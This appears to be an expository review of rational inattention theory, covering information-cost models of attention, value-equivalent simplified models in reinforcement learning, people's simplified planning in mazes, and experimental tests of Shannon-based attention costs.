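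These indices distinguish rational inattention from a similar theory, Xavier Gabaix's sparsity. In both, an agent responds weakly to minor variables and ignores the least important. But according to the review, in sparsity the modeller decides beforehand which variables the agent can respond to, such as the price of each good. A rationally inattentive agent could respond directly to the difference between the prices, and its behaviour wouldn't change if the modeller described the same situation with different variables.

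An agent that acts repeatedly can also compress its past observations. In *Dynamic Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2018) study an agent that tracks a moving target with a fixed number of bits per period and remembers all its signals. They prove that a one-dimensional signal in each period is enough, even if the target's future depends on many past values. If the agent received several signals, it could rewrite them so that all but one concerned only the past, but it would have done better to receive those earlier, when they could have improved its actions.

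When tomorrow's target depends only on today's, the best signal is today's target plus noise. Suppose the target keeps 90% of its value each period and then receives a new shock of variance 1. Its long-run variance is about 5.3. A single one-bit signal would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the target to a variance of 1.3, but one bit every period keeps it at 0.31 if the agent remembers past signals. When tomorrow's target also depends on yesterday's, the best signal generally mixes today's target with the best predictor of tomorrow's. The agent gives up a little accuracy now to start the next period better informed. In one of the paper's applications, firms don't carefully separate current rises in productivity from future ones, so they start hiring as soon as there is good news about the future.

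The review finds a similar pattern in saving problems, where the agent's own past choices affect the state. When the cost of attention is high or the stakes are low, the agent again relies on a noisy signal with few dimensions. The review's examples include work by Miao and colleagues.

### A few actions out of a continuum

A manager who can charge any price may still use only a few prices. In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, Matějka and Sims (2011) study an agent whose payoff depends only on the distance between its action and the state. They prove that the agent uses a finite number of actions if the payoff function is smooth enough and falls with distance, and the state is confined to a bounded range.

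The proof uses the previous section's condition on the weights, which requires a certain average to equal 1 for every action the agent uses. With a smooth payoff function, this average is an analytic function of the action, so its values on any small stretch determine it everywhere. If the agent used infinitely many actions within a bounded range, some of them would cluster around a point. Since the average would equal 1 at all of them, it would have to equal 1 for every possible action. But it must be lower for actions far outside the range of the state, where payoffs are always bad, so the agent can use only finitely many actions.

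Matějka and Sims show that when the state is unbounded, a continuous solution requires the state to equal the action plus an independent error with density proportional to e^(U/λ). The prior must therefore be the distribution of actions convolved with the distribution of that error. With a quadratic payoff, the error is normal with variance λ/2. A normal prior with variance above λ/2 meets this condition, which is why the manager in the previous section used a continuum of prices. If a smooth prior doesn't meet it, the agent uses only isolated actions.

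In one of their examples, the prior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −1 and 1, each with variance 1. At an attention price of 2, the boundary between using a continuum of actions and using just two, the agent learns only a noisy "high" or "low" and takes action 1 or −1. At a lower price it uses a continuum of actions. At higher prices it appears to keep two actions and bring them closer together.

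Intuitively, an agent gains little by using bits to make small adjustments to an action, and prevents larger errors by using them to choose more reliably among a few well-spaced actions. This may be why many sellers alternate between a regular price and a sale price even though their costs vary continuously. In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019) find that discrete actions are very likely to emerge under a Shannon limit, and extend the result to an investor choosing a portfolio. They warn economists not to infer that a price or portfolio is costly to change because it rarely changes.

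The exact number of actions predicted is sensitive to small changes in the problem. Matějka and Sims cut off a normal prior at three standard deviations, which removes about 0.3% of its probability. In their computed solution, the agent uses three actions and 0.33 nats of information, whereas the full normal prior would give a continuum of actions. At 0.39 nats, the agent uses five. They also note that visibly different plans can have almost the same value. In one case, the values differ only in the seventh decimal place. An agent could therefore use more actions than is optimal and lose almost nothing. For the same reason, computing solutions on a grid, as they do with 201 points, does little harm. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) justifies treating a continuous set of actions as a finely divided one.

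### Options the agent never considers

Marketing researchers have long observed that shoppers choose from a short list of products, the consideration set, and ignore the rest. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) shows that such lists follow from rational inattention and need not be assumed separately.

In their simplest case, exactly one of several goods is of high quality, and the consumer has a prior probability for each. Rank the goods by these probabilities, μ₁ being the highest. Let δ = e^(g/λ) − 1, where g is the extra payoff from the high-quality good. The consumer considers the good in position K only if

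μ_K > (μ₁ + … + μ_K) / (K + δ).

As the cost of attention falls, δ grows and the threshold drops towards zero. One of their examples has ten goods, each 80% as likely as the previous one to be the high-quality good, with g and λ both equal to 1.

| Good | Chance of being high quality | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 54% |
| Second | 18% | 32% |
| Third | 14% | 14% |
| Other seven together | 45% | Never |

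The fourth good just misses the list because its probability is 11.5% and it would need 11.6%. The consumer never buys any of the last seven goods, although there is a 45% chance that the high-quality good is among them. The consumer also makes mistakes among the three goods on the list. Whichever of the three the consumer picks, it is the high-quality good only 31% of the time.

When the goods' values are independent, the consumer ranks them by the prior average of e^(U/λ), where λ is the price of attention. This favours uncertain goods over safe ones with the same expected payoff, because a consumer who can investigate can avoid the bad outcomes. Caplin and colleagues compare a safe option worth 5.5 with five risky ones, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The consumer considers only the safe option when λ is 30 and all six options when it is 20. The safe option is dropped when λ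 is 2 but considered again when it is 1. It lets the consumer avoid investigating when λ is high, and when λ is low it is a fallback in case all the risky options are bad, which has a chance of 1 in 32. When λ is 2, the attention needed to identify that case outweighs the benefit.

If values are correlated, whether an option belongs on the list depends on the other options there. An option has an advantage if its value is high when the others' values are low. To test a new option, one can solve the problem without it and then compute its average in the condition on the weights. The option enters the list if that average exceeds 1. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) derives similar optimality conditions for a wider class of information costs.

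### Sharp categories

Some theories give the agent less freedom. In Ellis's theory, the agent can choose only among partitions of the states. Erik Mohlin's model of optimal categorisation also uses sharp groups, and the agent predicts each new case from the average of past cases in the same category. Narrow categories contain too few past cases to give a reliable average, so scarce data would limit detail even if attention were unlimited.

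A partition generally uses its bits less efficiently than the best noisy signal. For a normal variable with variance 4 and a limit of one bit, splitting the values into positive and negative leaves an average variance of 1.45, while the best noisy signal leaves 1. Both use the full bit. The partition uses part of its bit to separate 0.01 from −0.01, where a mistake hardly matters, and it cannot separate 0.01 from 5. The noisy signal is unreliable near zero but better at distinguishing values that are far apart.

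The two kinds of theory also predict different behaviour. Under a partition, the agent always takes the same action in the same state, apart from ties, and its action jumps at the boundary between groups. Under Shannon's measure, its action varies even when the state doesn't, and the probability of each action changes gradually with the payoffs. This holds even when the agent uses only a few actions. In Matějka and Sims's solutions, the ranges of states that lead to neighbouring actions overlap. For a state with extreme outliers, they briefly consider a partition into equal intervals, and note that the optimal actions are unevenly spaced and don't correspond to intervals.

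Sharp groups are still the better model when information comes already sorted, as it does with credit grades or pass marks. An agent that can't ask for a noisy signal halfway between two grades has to choose among the available partitions.

### Rare events and wrong priors

All these rules depend on the agent's prior. The theory doesn't require the prior to be correct, but Maćkowiak and colleagues point out in their review that a wrong one does more damage here than in models with fixed signals, because it also misdirects attention.

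Suppose an agent can protect itself against a disaster at a cost of 1, and loses 10 if the disaster strikes while it is unprotected. The condition on the weights implies that it ignores the danger whenever the probability it assigns to disaster is at or below

(e^(1/λ) − 1) / (e^(10/λ) − 1).

If attention costs 3 per nat, this threshold is about 1.5%, so an agent that correctly believes the risk is 1% optimally does nothing. At a cost of 1 per nat, the threshold is only about 1 in 12,800, so the agent watches for a 1% risk. Watching takes just 0.06 bits because there is little uncertainty to remove. The table shows what happens at this lower cost if the agent underestimates the risk.

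| Believed probability of disaster | Share of disasters missed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% |

An agent that underestimates the risk by a factor of ten misses about ten times as many disasters above the threshold and stops watching below it.

A prior can also have the right variance but the wrong shape. Suppose a variable is 0 except once in a thousand times, when it is 10. Its variance is about 0.1. A manager has a quadratic loss and an attention price of 1. If she believes the variable is normal with that variance, she ignores it because 0.1 is below the water level of 0.5, and she loses 0.1 on average. If she knew the true distribution, she could identify the rare event every time at an attention cost of less than 0.01. Similarly, Matějka and Sims find that when the state has a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional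 huge values, the agent ignores ordinary fluctuations and attends only to outliers. Attending only to large, rare events can therefore be optimal, but only for an agent that already believes they can happen.

Such an error is hard to correct from within the model. In Caplin and colleagues' example with ten goods, processing information doesn't change the consumer's probability for any excluded good. A consumer who wrongly leaves a good off the list collects no evidence about it. Similarly, an agent that has stopped watching for a disaster learns about it only when it happens. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to fit repeated decisions best. They doubt that a driver would pick out exactly the right information when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control. People get the least practice with rare disasters, so the assumption that they direct their attention in the best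 way is weakest there.

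## Choosing a simplified model of a whole environment

Dean's seller knows what each price earns at each level of demand, and is unsure only about demand. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know what its actions lead to or which outcomes are rewarded, and has to learn both by acting. It needs to simplify its model of how the whole environment works.

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next situation is s′. They call the situations states, but in rational inattention the state is whatever the agent is uncertain about, which here is the full set of rewards and transition probabilities. With 1,000 situations and four actions, that set contains 4,000 rewards and almost 4 million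 free probabilities.

### Models that give the same values

A plan, or policy, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each situation. To evaluate a plan, the agent can start with any guess v(s) about how much future reward each situation is worth, and then update it:

new v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next situations. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent repeats this step, known as a Bellman update, its guess converges to the plan's true value.

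Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model should matter to an agent that plans in this way only through these updates. Given a set of plans and a set of value functions, they call two models value equivalent if both models give the same update for every pairing of a plan and a value function from those sets.

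For example, suppose an action leads to rooms A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the agent values the rooms at 4, 2 and 0. The expected value is 1.4. A simpler model that leaves out room B and gives A probability 0.35 and C probability 0.65 has the same expected value. But if the agent valued B at 1 and the other rooms at 0, the expected value would be 0.3 under the true model and 0 under the simpler one.

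The same idea lets an agent ignore irrelevant detail. If the colour of the walls affects neither rewards nor movement, the agent can model the colours in any way without changing the updates for any value function that ignores colour.

Each plan or value function added to the sets can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model is equivalent for every plan and every value function. If v is zero everywhere, the update for a plan that takes action a in situation s is just the reward r(s, a). Changing the value of one situation to 1 raises the update by γ times the probability of reaching that situation. Repeating this for every action and situation would reveal the entire environment. So if an agent can't represent the true model, no model it can represent will be equivalent for every plan and value function.

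An agent that needs fewer value functions has much more freedom in choosing a model. With 1,000 situations, each transition distribution has 999 free numbers, but ten value functions impose only ten equations on them.

The usual way to learn a model is to choose the one that makes the observed transitions most likely. Grimm and colleagues show that this can select a model that isn't value equivalent even when the agent could have represented one that is. For example, an agent with a small model might use most of it to predict the flicker of a television screen, because the flicker makes up most of what the agent sees.

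*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), by Grimm and his co-authors, relaxed the requirement by comparing the final values of plans instead of single updates. Its main result, as Arumugam and Van Roy summarise it in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), is that if a model gives the right final value for every deterministic plan, the best plan in the model is also best in the true environment. They add that the 2021 paper attributes the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, to this kind of training.

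### Compressing beliefs about the environment

Even an exactly value-equivalent model may require more information than an agent can acquire. Arumugam and Van Roy therefore allow the simplified model to be somewhat wrong and look for the one that requires the least information. Their agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It begins with a prior over possible environments.

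The distortion d between two models is the largest squared difference between their updates for the same plan, value function and situation, across all the chosen plans, all the chosen value functions and all situations. An error of 0.1 in one reward gives a distortion of 0.01. Shifting 5% of the probability from a situation worth 10 to one worth nothing changes the update by 0.5, which gives a distortion of 0.25. Because d depends only on the largest difference, a mistake about a rare situation counts as much as an equal mistake about a common one.

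Next comes the rate-distortion problem, with environments in place of single states. If M* is the true environment and M̃ the simplified model, then

R(D) = min I(M*; M̃), subject to E[d(M*, M̃)] ≤ D.

The agent doesn't know the true environment M*, so it cannot compress M* directly. Instead, it chooses a rule that gives the probability of using each simplified model for every environment it considers possible. The mutual information between the environment and the simplified model depends on the agent's current beliefs, as does the expected distortion.

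A small example shows the trade-off. A machine has two levers and two buttons, and the agent picks one of each on every play. One lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other gives nothing, while one button adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing. If all four combinations of better lever and better button are equally likely, identifying the environment takes 2 bits. A model that records only the better lever and assumes that either button adds 0.05 takes 1 bit. Its predictions are always off by 0.05, so its distortion is 0.0025. A model that predicts 0.5 for everything takes 0 bits, but its distortion is 0.25.

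### Acting on the simplified model

In each episode, the agent in Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, goes through six steps:

1. It computes the compression rule that meets the distortion limit D with the least information, given its current beliefs.
2. It draws one environment at random from those beliefs.
3. It applies the rule to that environment to get a simplified model.
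4. It finds the best plan for the simplified model.
5. It follows that plan for H steps.
6. It uses what it observed to update its beliefs about the true environment.

Without the first and third steps, this is posterior sampling, an extension of a method William Thompson proposed in 1933. The random draw makes the agent explore. If the agent gives an environment a 10% chance of being the true one, it acts as though it were in that environment in about 10% of episodes, until new evidence changes that probability. The compression makes this exploration more selective. When two environments lead to the same simplified model, the agent follows the same plan in both and makes no special effort to tell them apart.

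Arumugam and Van Roy measure performance by regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not following the best plan for the true environment. Averaged over the prior, its total regret over K episodes is at most

√(Γ̄ · K · R(D)) + 2KH√D.

R(D) is the information needed to specify the simplified model, given the agent's initial beliefs. Γ̄ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which for a single episode is the squared expected regret divided by the information the agent gains about the simplified model. Regret is measured against the best plan in that model. Γ̄ thus limits the agent's expected regret in episodes where it learns little. R(D) can be in bits or nats as long as Γ̄ uses the same unit.

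The first term bounds the regret the agent incurs while it learns. If the agent gains i units of information in an episode, its expected regret against the simplified model in that episode is at most √(Γ̄i). Its total gain over all K episodes is at most R(D), and the sum of the square roots is largest when the gain is the same in every episode. The first term is therefore K√(Γ̄R(D)/K). It grows with the square root of K, so the average per episode falls towards zero as K increases.

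The second term is the loss from using a wrong model. The agent may undervalue the best plan, and it may overvalue the plan it chooses. Each error grows by at most √D per step on average, so over the H steps of an episode the two add up to at most 2H√D. This loss persists no matter how many episodes the agent plays. On the machine with two buttons, √D is 0.05, so the term allows a loss of up to 0.1 per play. An agent that plans with the one-bit model picks a button blindly and loses 0.05 on average.

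The best level of detail therefore depends on how long the agent will use the model. Suppose H is 10 and Γ̄ is 100. An exact model requires 1,600 units of information, while a simplified model with D = 0.0001 requires 100. The table gives the guaranteed limits on average regret per episode. An agent can lose at most 10 in an episode.

| Episodes | Exact model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
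| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The simplified model has the better guarantee up to about 2.25 million episodes, after which the exact model's accuracy outweighs the effort of learning it.

### An agent that can hold R bits

A designer may know how much information an agent can store but not what distortion to accept. Suppose the agent can acquire and keep only R bits about its environment. Let D(R) be the lowest expected distortion it can achieve with them. Arumugam and Van Roy set the distortion limit to D(R), and the bound becomes

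√(Γ̄ · K · R) + 2KH√D(R).

More capacity lowers the second term but raises the first, because the agent tries to learn more. If it has only a few episodes, it may get a better guarantee by leaving some capacity unused.

In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) distinguish this capacity, which limits what the agent learns about the environment, from the limit that most researchers on bounded agents have used. The more common limit is on the information that passes from the current situation to the action each time the agent acts. An agent that has to discover a four-digit code must learn about 13 bits, but afterwards it enters the same digits every time, whatever it sees. An agent told to copy whatever symbol appears on a screen has nothing to learn about its environment, but it must process information at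 every step.

The common approach doesn't explain exploration because it includes no beliefs about an unknown environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* points out that a limit on the model also limits the plan. The agent derives its plan from the simplified model, so the plan can't contain more information about the environment than the model does, and it may contain much less. An agent could save bits by compressing its beliefs directly into a plan, as the rationally inattentive agent does in a single decision, but it could not easily reuse that plan if its goals changed.

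### An environment made of many parts

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate their method with an environment made up of N smaller parts, each an environment itself. Each action takes effect in every part at once, and the agent receives the sum of their rewards. Rewards in part n are at most 1/n, so later parts matter less. An agent using posterior sampling would try to learn every part. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that learning the first M parts, with M much smaller than N, should be enough for good performance.

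That depends on how much the later parts add up to. If the rewards in every part can reach 1/n, the parts after M can together be worth up to

1/(M + 1) + … + 1/N ≈ ln(N/M)

per step. With a million parts, the first thousand can be worth up to 7.5 and the rest up to 6.9. An agent that wanted to leave out no more than 0.1 would have to learn about 905,000 parts. To leave out no more than a tenth of the possible total, it would still need about 237,000. If the limits fell as 1/n² instead, ten parts would bring the remainder below 0.1 however many parts there were.

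These figures may overstate the loss, because the ignored parts matter only if they would change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the nth part makes one of them, chosen at random, better by 1/n. The contributions of the parts after the first thousand largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 1.3 for the first thousand. An agent that ignored the later parts would rarely choose the wrong action, and would lose little when it did.

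But the distortion measure doesn't account for this cancellation. If each part has several situations of its own, the combined environment contains every combination of them, including one in which nearly all the errors point the same way. The later parts count as important because the measure takes the worst case. Ignoring them is justified only if rewards fall faster than 1/n or the distortion measure averages over situations.

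### What the guarantee assumes

The agent needs a complete prior over environments and must update its beliefs exactly. It also computes the best compression in every episode without any computational effort, although the standard algorithm can't handle a continuous range of simplified models. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* adds that the agent must be able to find the best plan for any model just as effortlessly, which is probably unrealistic for both animals and machines. The paper offers no experiments on full environments because of the computation involved.

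It argues that acting on beliefs may be harder than forming them. In behavioural tests, mice distinguish orientations only when they differ by 20 to 30 degrees, but recordings from their visual areas show sensitivity to differences of 0.37 degrees.

Its simulations cover a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. With ten options, an agent with a heavy penalty on information never learned to choose well. With intermediate penalties, agents approached the best option faster than ordinary Thompson sampling did, because they spent less time on options that were unlikely to be much better.

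One result from these simulations doesn't follow from the theory. With three options, the agent chose almost at random when the penalty on information was very high, and the paper concludes that even exploiting information was no longer worthwhile. But always choosing the option with the best expected payoff uses no information, so it should remain optimal however high the penalty is. A more likely cause is the Blahut-Arimoto procedure, which starts with equal weights. When the penalty is high, each round barely changes the weights, so they stay nearly equal unless the procedure runs for a very long time.

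The bound also requires Γ̄ to be finite, which Arumugam and Van Roy assume and leave for later work to prove. By comparing their results with known ones for finite environments, they suggest that it is roughly H². The difficulty of discovering something nobody yet knows, which Sims thought bits measure poorly, enters the bound through Γ̄, which is large when useful facts are hard to uncover. But a single Γ̄ has to cover the worst episode, so the bound is the same whether a few facts or all of them are hard to uncover.

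The bound holds only if the distortion measure covers every deterministic plan and all the resulting value functions, so an agent interested in just a few plans can't use that to justify a coarser model. Arumugam and Van Roy therefore propose a second measure, which compares only how much each action is worth in each situation if the agent acts optimally afterwards. When the agent allows no distortion, the learning term grows in proportion to the number of situations, |S|, under the first measure, but only with √(|S|H) under the second, where H is the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 situations and 10 steps, the second is about ten times smaller.

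### Merging situations as the price changes

The simplified models in this method still contain every original situation, whereas systems such as MuZero plan with a smaller set of situations that they learn. Arumugam and Van Roy sketch a version that groups the situations into Z abstract ones. The information needed then grows at most roughly with Z² times the number of actions, even if the original environment has infinitely many situations. They conjecture but do not prove a similar regret bound for this version.

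Robot maps offer a more concrete way to merge situations. *Q-Tree Search* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2020) starts from a grid of cells, each with some probability of containing an obstacle. The robot divides the map into quarters, each quarter into four, and so on down to single cells. If it stops dividing a region early, it treats all the cells there as one. The best map maximises the information kept about obstacles minus a penalty for each bit used to locate a cell.

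Dividing a region into four equal quarters takes 2 bits. If one quarter is full of obstacles and the others are empty, the division provides 0.81 bits of information about obstacles, so it is worthwhile when the penalty per bit is below about 0.41. If the chances of an obstacle in the four quarters are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the division provides only 0.015 bits and is worthwhile only when the penalty is below about 0.007. Dividing an empty region is never worthwhile. As the penalty falls, the map therefore gains detail first where free space meets obstacles.

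Sometimes a division is useful only because it allows a later one. Suppose that half the cells in every quarter of a region are blocked. Dividing the region into quarters reveals nothing about where the obstacles are, but dividing the quarters into cells reveals exactly where they are. The two divisions use 4 bits and provide 1, so together they are worthwhile if each bit used counts for less than 0.25 of a bit provided. An algorithm that evaluated each division on its own would stop too early, so the method includes the gains from later divisions when it evaluates an earlier one.

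This objective rewards information about obstacles wherever they are. A robot using it might map a distant wall in detail even if none of its routes passed nearby, whereas a value-equivalent model could leave the wall out.

### How people simplify a maze

People planning a route seem to leave out obstacles that don't matter. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person chooses a subset of the obstacles in a maze, plans as if the others weren't there, and then follows that plan in the real maze. The value of a subset c is

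U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan in the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well it works in the real one, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the subset. Every step towards the goal costs 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step. An obstacle on the obvious route easily meets this test, because someone who ignored it would plan to walk straight through it.

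The cost here is the number of obstacles, not the number of bits needed to describe them. If every shape, orientation and position on the grid were equally likely, each four-square obstacle would take about 11 bits to describe, so the number of bits would be roughly proportional to the number of obstacles. The two measures would differ if some obstacles were easier to predict than others. For example, a row of obstacles at regular intervals takes few bits to describe but still counts as many obstacles.

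In the first experiment, participants moved a dot through twelve mazes, each on an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers analysed data from 161 people. To make predictions, they solved the maze for all 128 subsets of the obstacles and worked out how likely each obstacle was to be included. If an obstacle's predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, its awareness rating was about 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

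Later experiments tested other explanations. In one with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan in advance. In another with 156 people, some obstacles affected the best route but lay far from it. Half of these participants were asked to recall which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

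The model predicted what the original planners remembered even after the researchers accounted for the answers of two new groups. One group of 88 participants saw the same patterns during an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail along an earlier participant's route without planning. These groups were used to check whether people simply remember what they look at or pass. In a further test, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to inspect the ones the model included.

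Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and the obstacles that standard search algorithms would run into. On all nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is strong evidence that people concentrate on obstacles relevant to their plans, but weaker evidence for the exact cost, since many costs that rise with the number of obstacles would make similar predictions. The model also does not explain how people find a good subset of obstacles, since solving 128 versions of a maze takes more work than solving the original.

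da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of these datasets and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. They found that attention spills over to nearby obstacles. People who were more aware of an obstacle's closest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself, while awareness of the most distant ones had the opposite effect. This held even after the researchers accounted for the original model's predictions. People also came closer to those predictions when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. A cost that only counts obstacles can't explain either pattern, because it charges the same for an obstacle wherever it is.

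## Which measure of information cost fits how attention works

Every information cost so far has used Shannon's measures, except the count of obstacles in the maze experiments. Many of the results about how much detail to model depend on that choice. Under Shannon's measures, splitting the states into two equally likely groups takes the same number of bits no matter which states are grouped together, and watching for a rare event takes very few. There are strong theoretical arguments for these measures, but people in laboratory experiments depart from their predictions in at least two systematic ways, and economists have proposed several replacements.

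### The case from coding

Suppose four states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and someone who sees the state must report it in zeros and ones. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 give the most common state the shortest word. A report then takes 1.75 digits on average, which equals the entropy of the four states, and no error-free code has a lower average. If reports may contain errors, Shannon's theorem shows that the minimum average over long runs of states is the mutual information between state and report. So if each digit takes a fixed amount of attention and the agent uses the best code, the attention it uses is proportional to mutual information.

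This argument holds only if the agent can design its own signals and faces similar decisions often enough for long codes to be worthwhile. It also assumes that the encoder knows the state exactly before encoding it. Coding theory counts the bits needed to pass information on, but not the effort of reading the state.

Shannon also derived entropy from three axioms. Two are mild, requiring that small changes in probability change uncertainty only slightly and that more equally likely states mean more uncertainty. The third, the grouping axiom, requires total uncertainty to be the same whether the agent resolves it in one step or several. Dean's seller, for example, starts with 1.46 bits of uncertainty about demand. Asking first whether demand is good resolves 0.65 bits. Five times in six the answer is no, and the seller must then separate medium demand from bad, which takes another 0.97 bits.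 The total is 0.65 + (5/6)(0.97) = 1.46. Asking first whether demand is bad gives the same total, 0.92 + (2/3)(0.81) = 1.46. Shannon proved that only entropy satisfies all three axioms, up to the choice of unit.

Other measures fail the third one. A simple alternative is 1 − Σp², the chance that two independent draws from the prior differ. By this measure, learning whether demand is good reduces uncertainty by 0.28 if "not good" is a single state, but by only 0.21 if it consists of medium and bad.

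Scoring forecasts also leads to mutual information. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the state that occurs. She does best on average by reporting her true beliefs, and a signal raises her expected score by exactly its mutual information with the state. With three or more states, the logarithmic score is the only smooth rule, up to scale and an added constant, that both rewards honesty and depends only on the probability given to the state that occurred. Because of this second property, it gives no credit for near misses. If there are 51 red balls on a screen and she gave that number a probability of 10%, her score is the same whether she put the other 90% on 50 and 52 or on 5 and 95.

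### When splitting a state changes nothing

Nobody observes information costs directly, so it helps to know what Shannon's measure implies for choices. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) identify one distinguishing implication, which they call invariance under compression. If each action has the same payoff in both of two states, merging those states or splitting one into several doesn't change how often the agent takes any action. For example, if weather doesn't affect a seller's profits, an economist can include it in the list of states or leave it out without changing the predicted choices.

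They compare Shannon's measure with a broad class of costs of the form

K = E[T(q)] − T(p),

where p is the prior, q is the posterior and T is a fixed convex function. The agent pays for the expected change in T. Economists call such costs uniformly posterior-separable, and Shannon's is the case where T is entropy multiplied by −λ. Caplin and colleagues prove that within this class only Shannon's cost satisfies invariance under compression.

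Most of the proof shows that T must be a sum of one term, t, for each state. The last step finds the form of t. Let q₁ and q₂ be the posterior probabilities of some state when the agent takes the first and the second of two actions. At the optimum, the payoffs determine the difference t′(q₁) − t′(q₂). Splitting the state in two and giving one part a share s of its probability changes neither payoffs nor behaviour, so t′(sq₁) − t′(sq₂) must have the same value for every s. Only a logarithm has this property, so t′(q) is λ ln q plus a constant, and integrating it gives Shannon's formula.

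Caplin and colleagues consider the compression axiom only superficially similar to the grouping axiom, since grouping restricts a measure of uncertainty and compression restricts choices. They see compression as characteristic of an ideal machine for encoding states, which would waste nothing on differences that don't affect payoffs. The axiom singles out Shannon's cost only within the class of cost functions they consider. Outside that class, an agent whose cost is the square of mutual information also treats states with equal payoffs alike.

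### Counting red and blue balls

Telling 49 red balls apart from 51 in a set of 100 is much harder than telling 10 from 90. Yet if the two possibilities are equally likely and the rewards are the same, the Shannon cost of reaching a given accuracy is the same in both tasks. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, conclude from a series of such tasks that people adjust their attention to incentives, as rational inattention predicts, but not in the way a constant price per bit implies.

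The 2018 manuscript of that paper, by Dean and Neligh, describes four experiments. In each, people saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose among actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. They knew the prior probabilities, and because they had no time limit, anyone willing to count could have been right every time.

An experiment by Dean and Neligh supports the theory in general. It follows Matějka and McKay's example in which a new option makes an old one more popular. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, and payoffs were percentage chances of winning $20. A safe option always paid 50, and a second paid 30 or 40 with 49 red balls and 52 or 55 with 51, so there was little reason to look closely. They then added a third option that paid 100 with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51 red balls, the 28 participants chose the second option 28% of the time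 without the third option and 56% with it. This could not happen if attention were fixed, because a new option could then only take choices away from the old ones.

Another experiment tested compression. The number of red balls was equally likely to be any of between 8 and 20 values around 50. One action paid $10 if the number was in the lower half of the range, and the other paid $10 if it was in the upper half. Every state in the same half had the same payoffs, so a Shannon agent would be equally accurate in all of them. But the 23 participants made more mistakes near the middle, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each additional ball away from 50.

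An earlier version, by Dean and Neligh (2017), also reported a letter-recognition task, in which compression was a reasonable approximation. The later manuscript omits this task for brevity, but it matters for interpreting the other results because it suggests that Shannon's measure fails where states have a natural order that the senses respond to, and may work well enough where they have no such order.

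Compression also implies that accuracy should be the same in states with the same payoffs, however common each state is. Caplin and colleagues cite Woodford (2012) for evidence against this. In one experiment he discusses, Shaw and Shaw (1977) asked people to identify letters that flashed up at different positions on a display. Only naming the letter correctly counted, so a Shannon agent would do equally well at every position, but people did better where letters appeared more often.

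### Weak responses to higher stakes

The second systematic departure from the Shannon model is that accuracy responds too weakly to incentives. In the ball-counting experiment from Dean's lectures, accuracy rose only from 67% to 75% as the stake rose from 5 to 95 points. For a Shannon agent, the cost of information equals the stake divided by the log odds of being right. That gives about 7 points per nat at the lowest stake and 86 at the highest, a twelvefold rise in a cost the model assumes is constant.

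Averaging across people can exaggerate this effect. If some people find the task easy and others find it nearly impossible, their combined accuracy responds slowly even if each of them faces a constant cost per bit. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's accuracy at different pairs of stakes. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly for a constant cost per bit in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly too fast in 8. The person-by-person figures in Dean's lecture are less one-sided but lean the same way.

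Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found the same pattern with money prizes of $2, $10, $20 and $30. The implied price of attention rose with the prize both in an easier task, where 41 people had to tell 47 red balls from 53, and in a harder one, where 46 people had to tell 49 from 51.

A weak response here might only mean that $30 isn't worth fifteen times as much to people as $2. To adjust for this, Caplin and Dean estimated each person's attitude to risk from choices between lotteries. They focused on 50 people whose data allowed a precise test. Before the adjustment, 17 of them had a significantly higher implied price at $30 than at $2. After it, 13 still did, and 2 had a significantly lower one. Dean and Neligh avoided the problem by paying people in chances of winning a prize.

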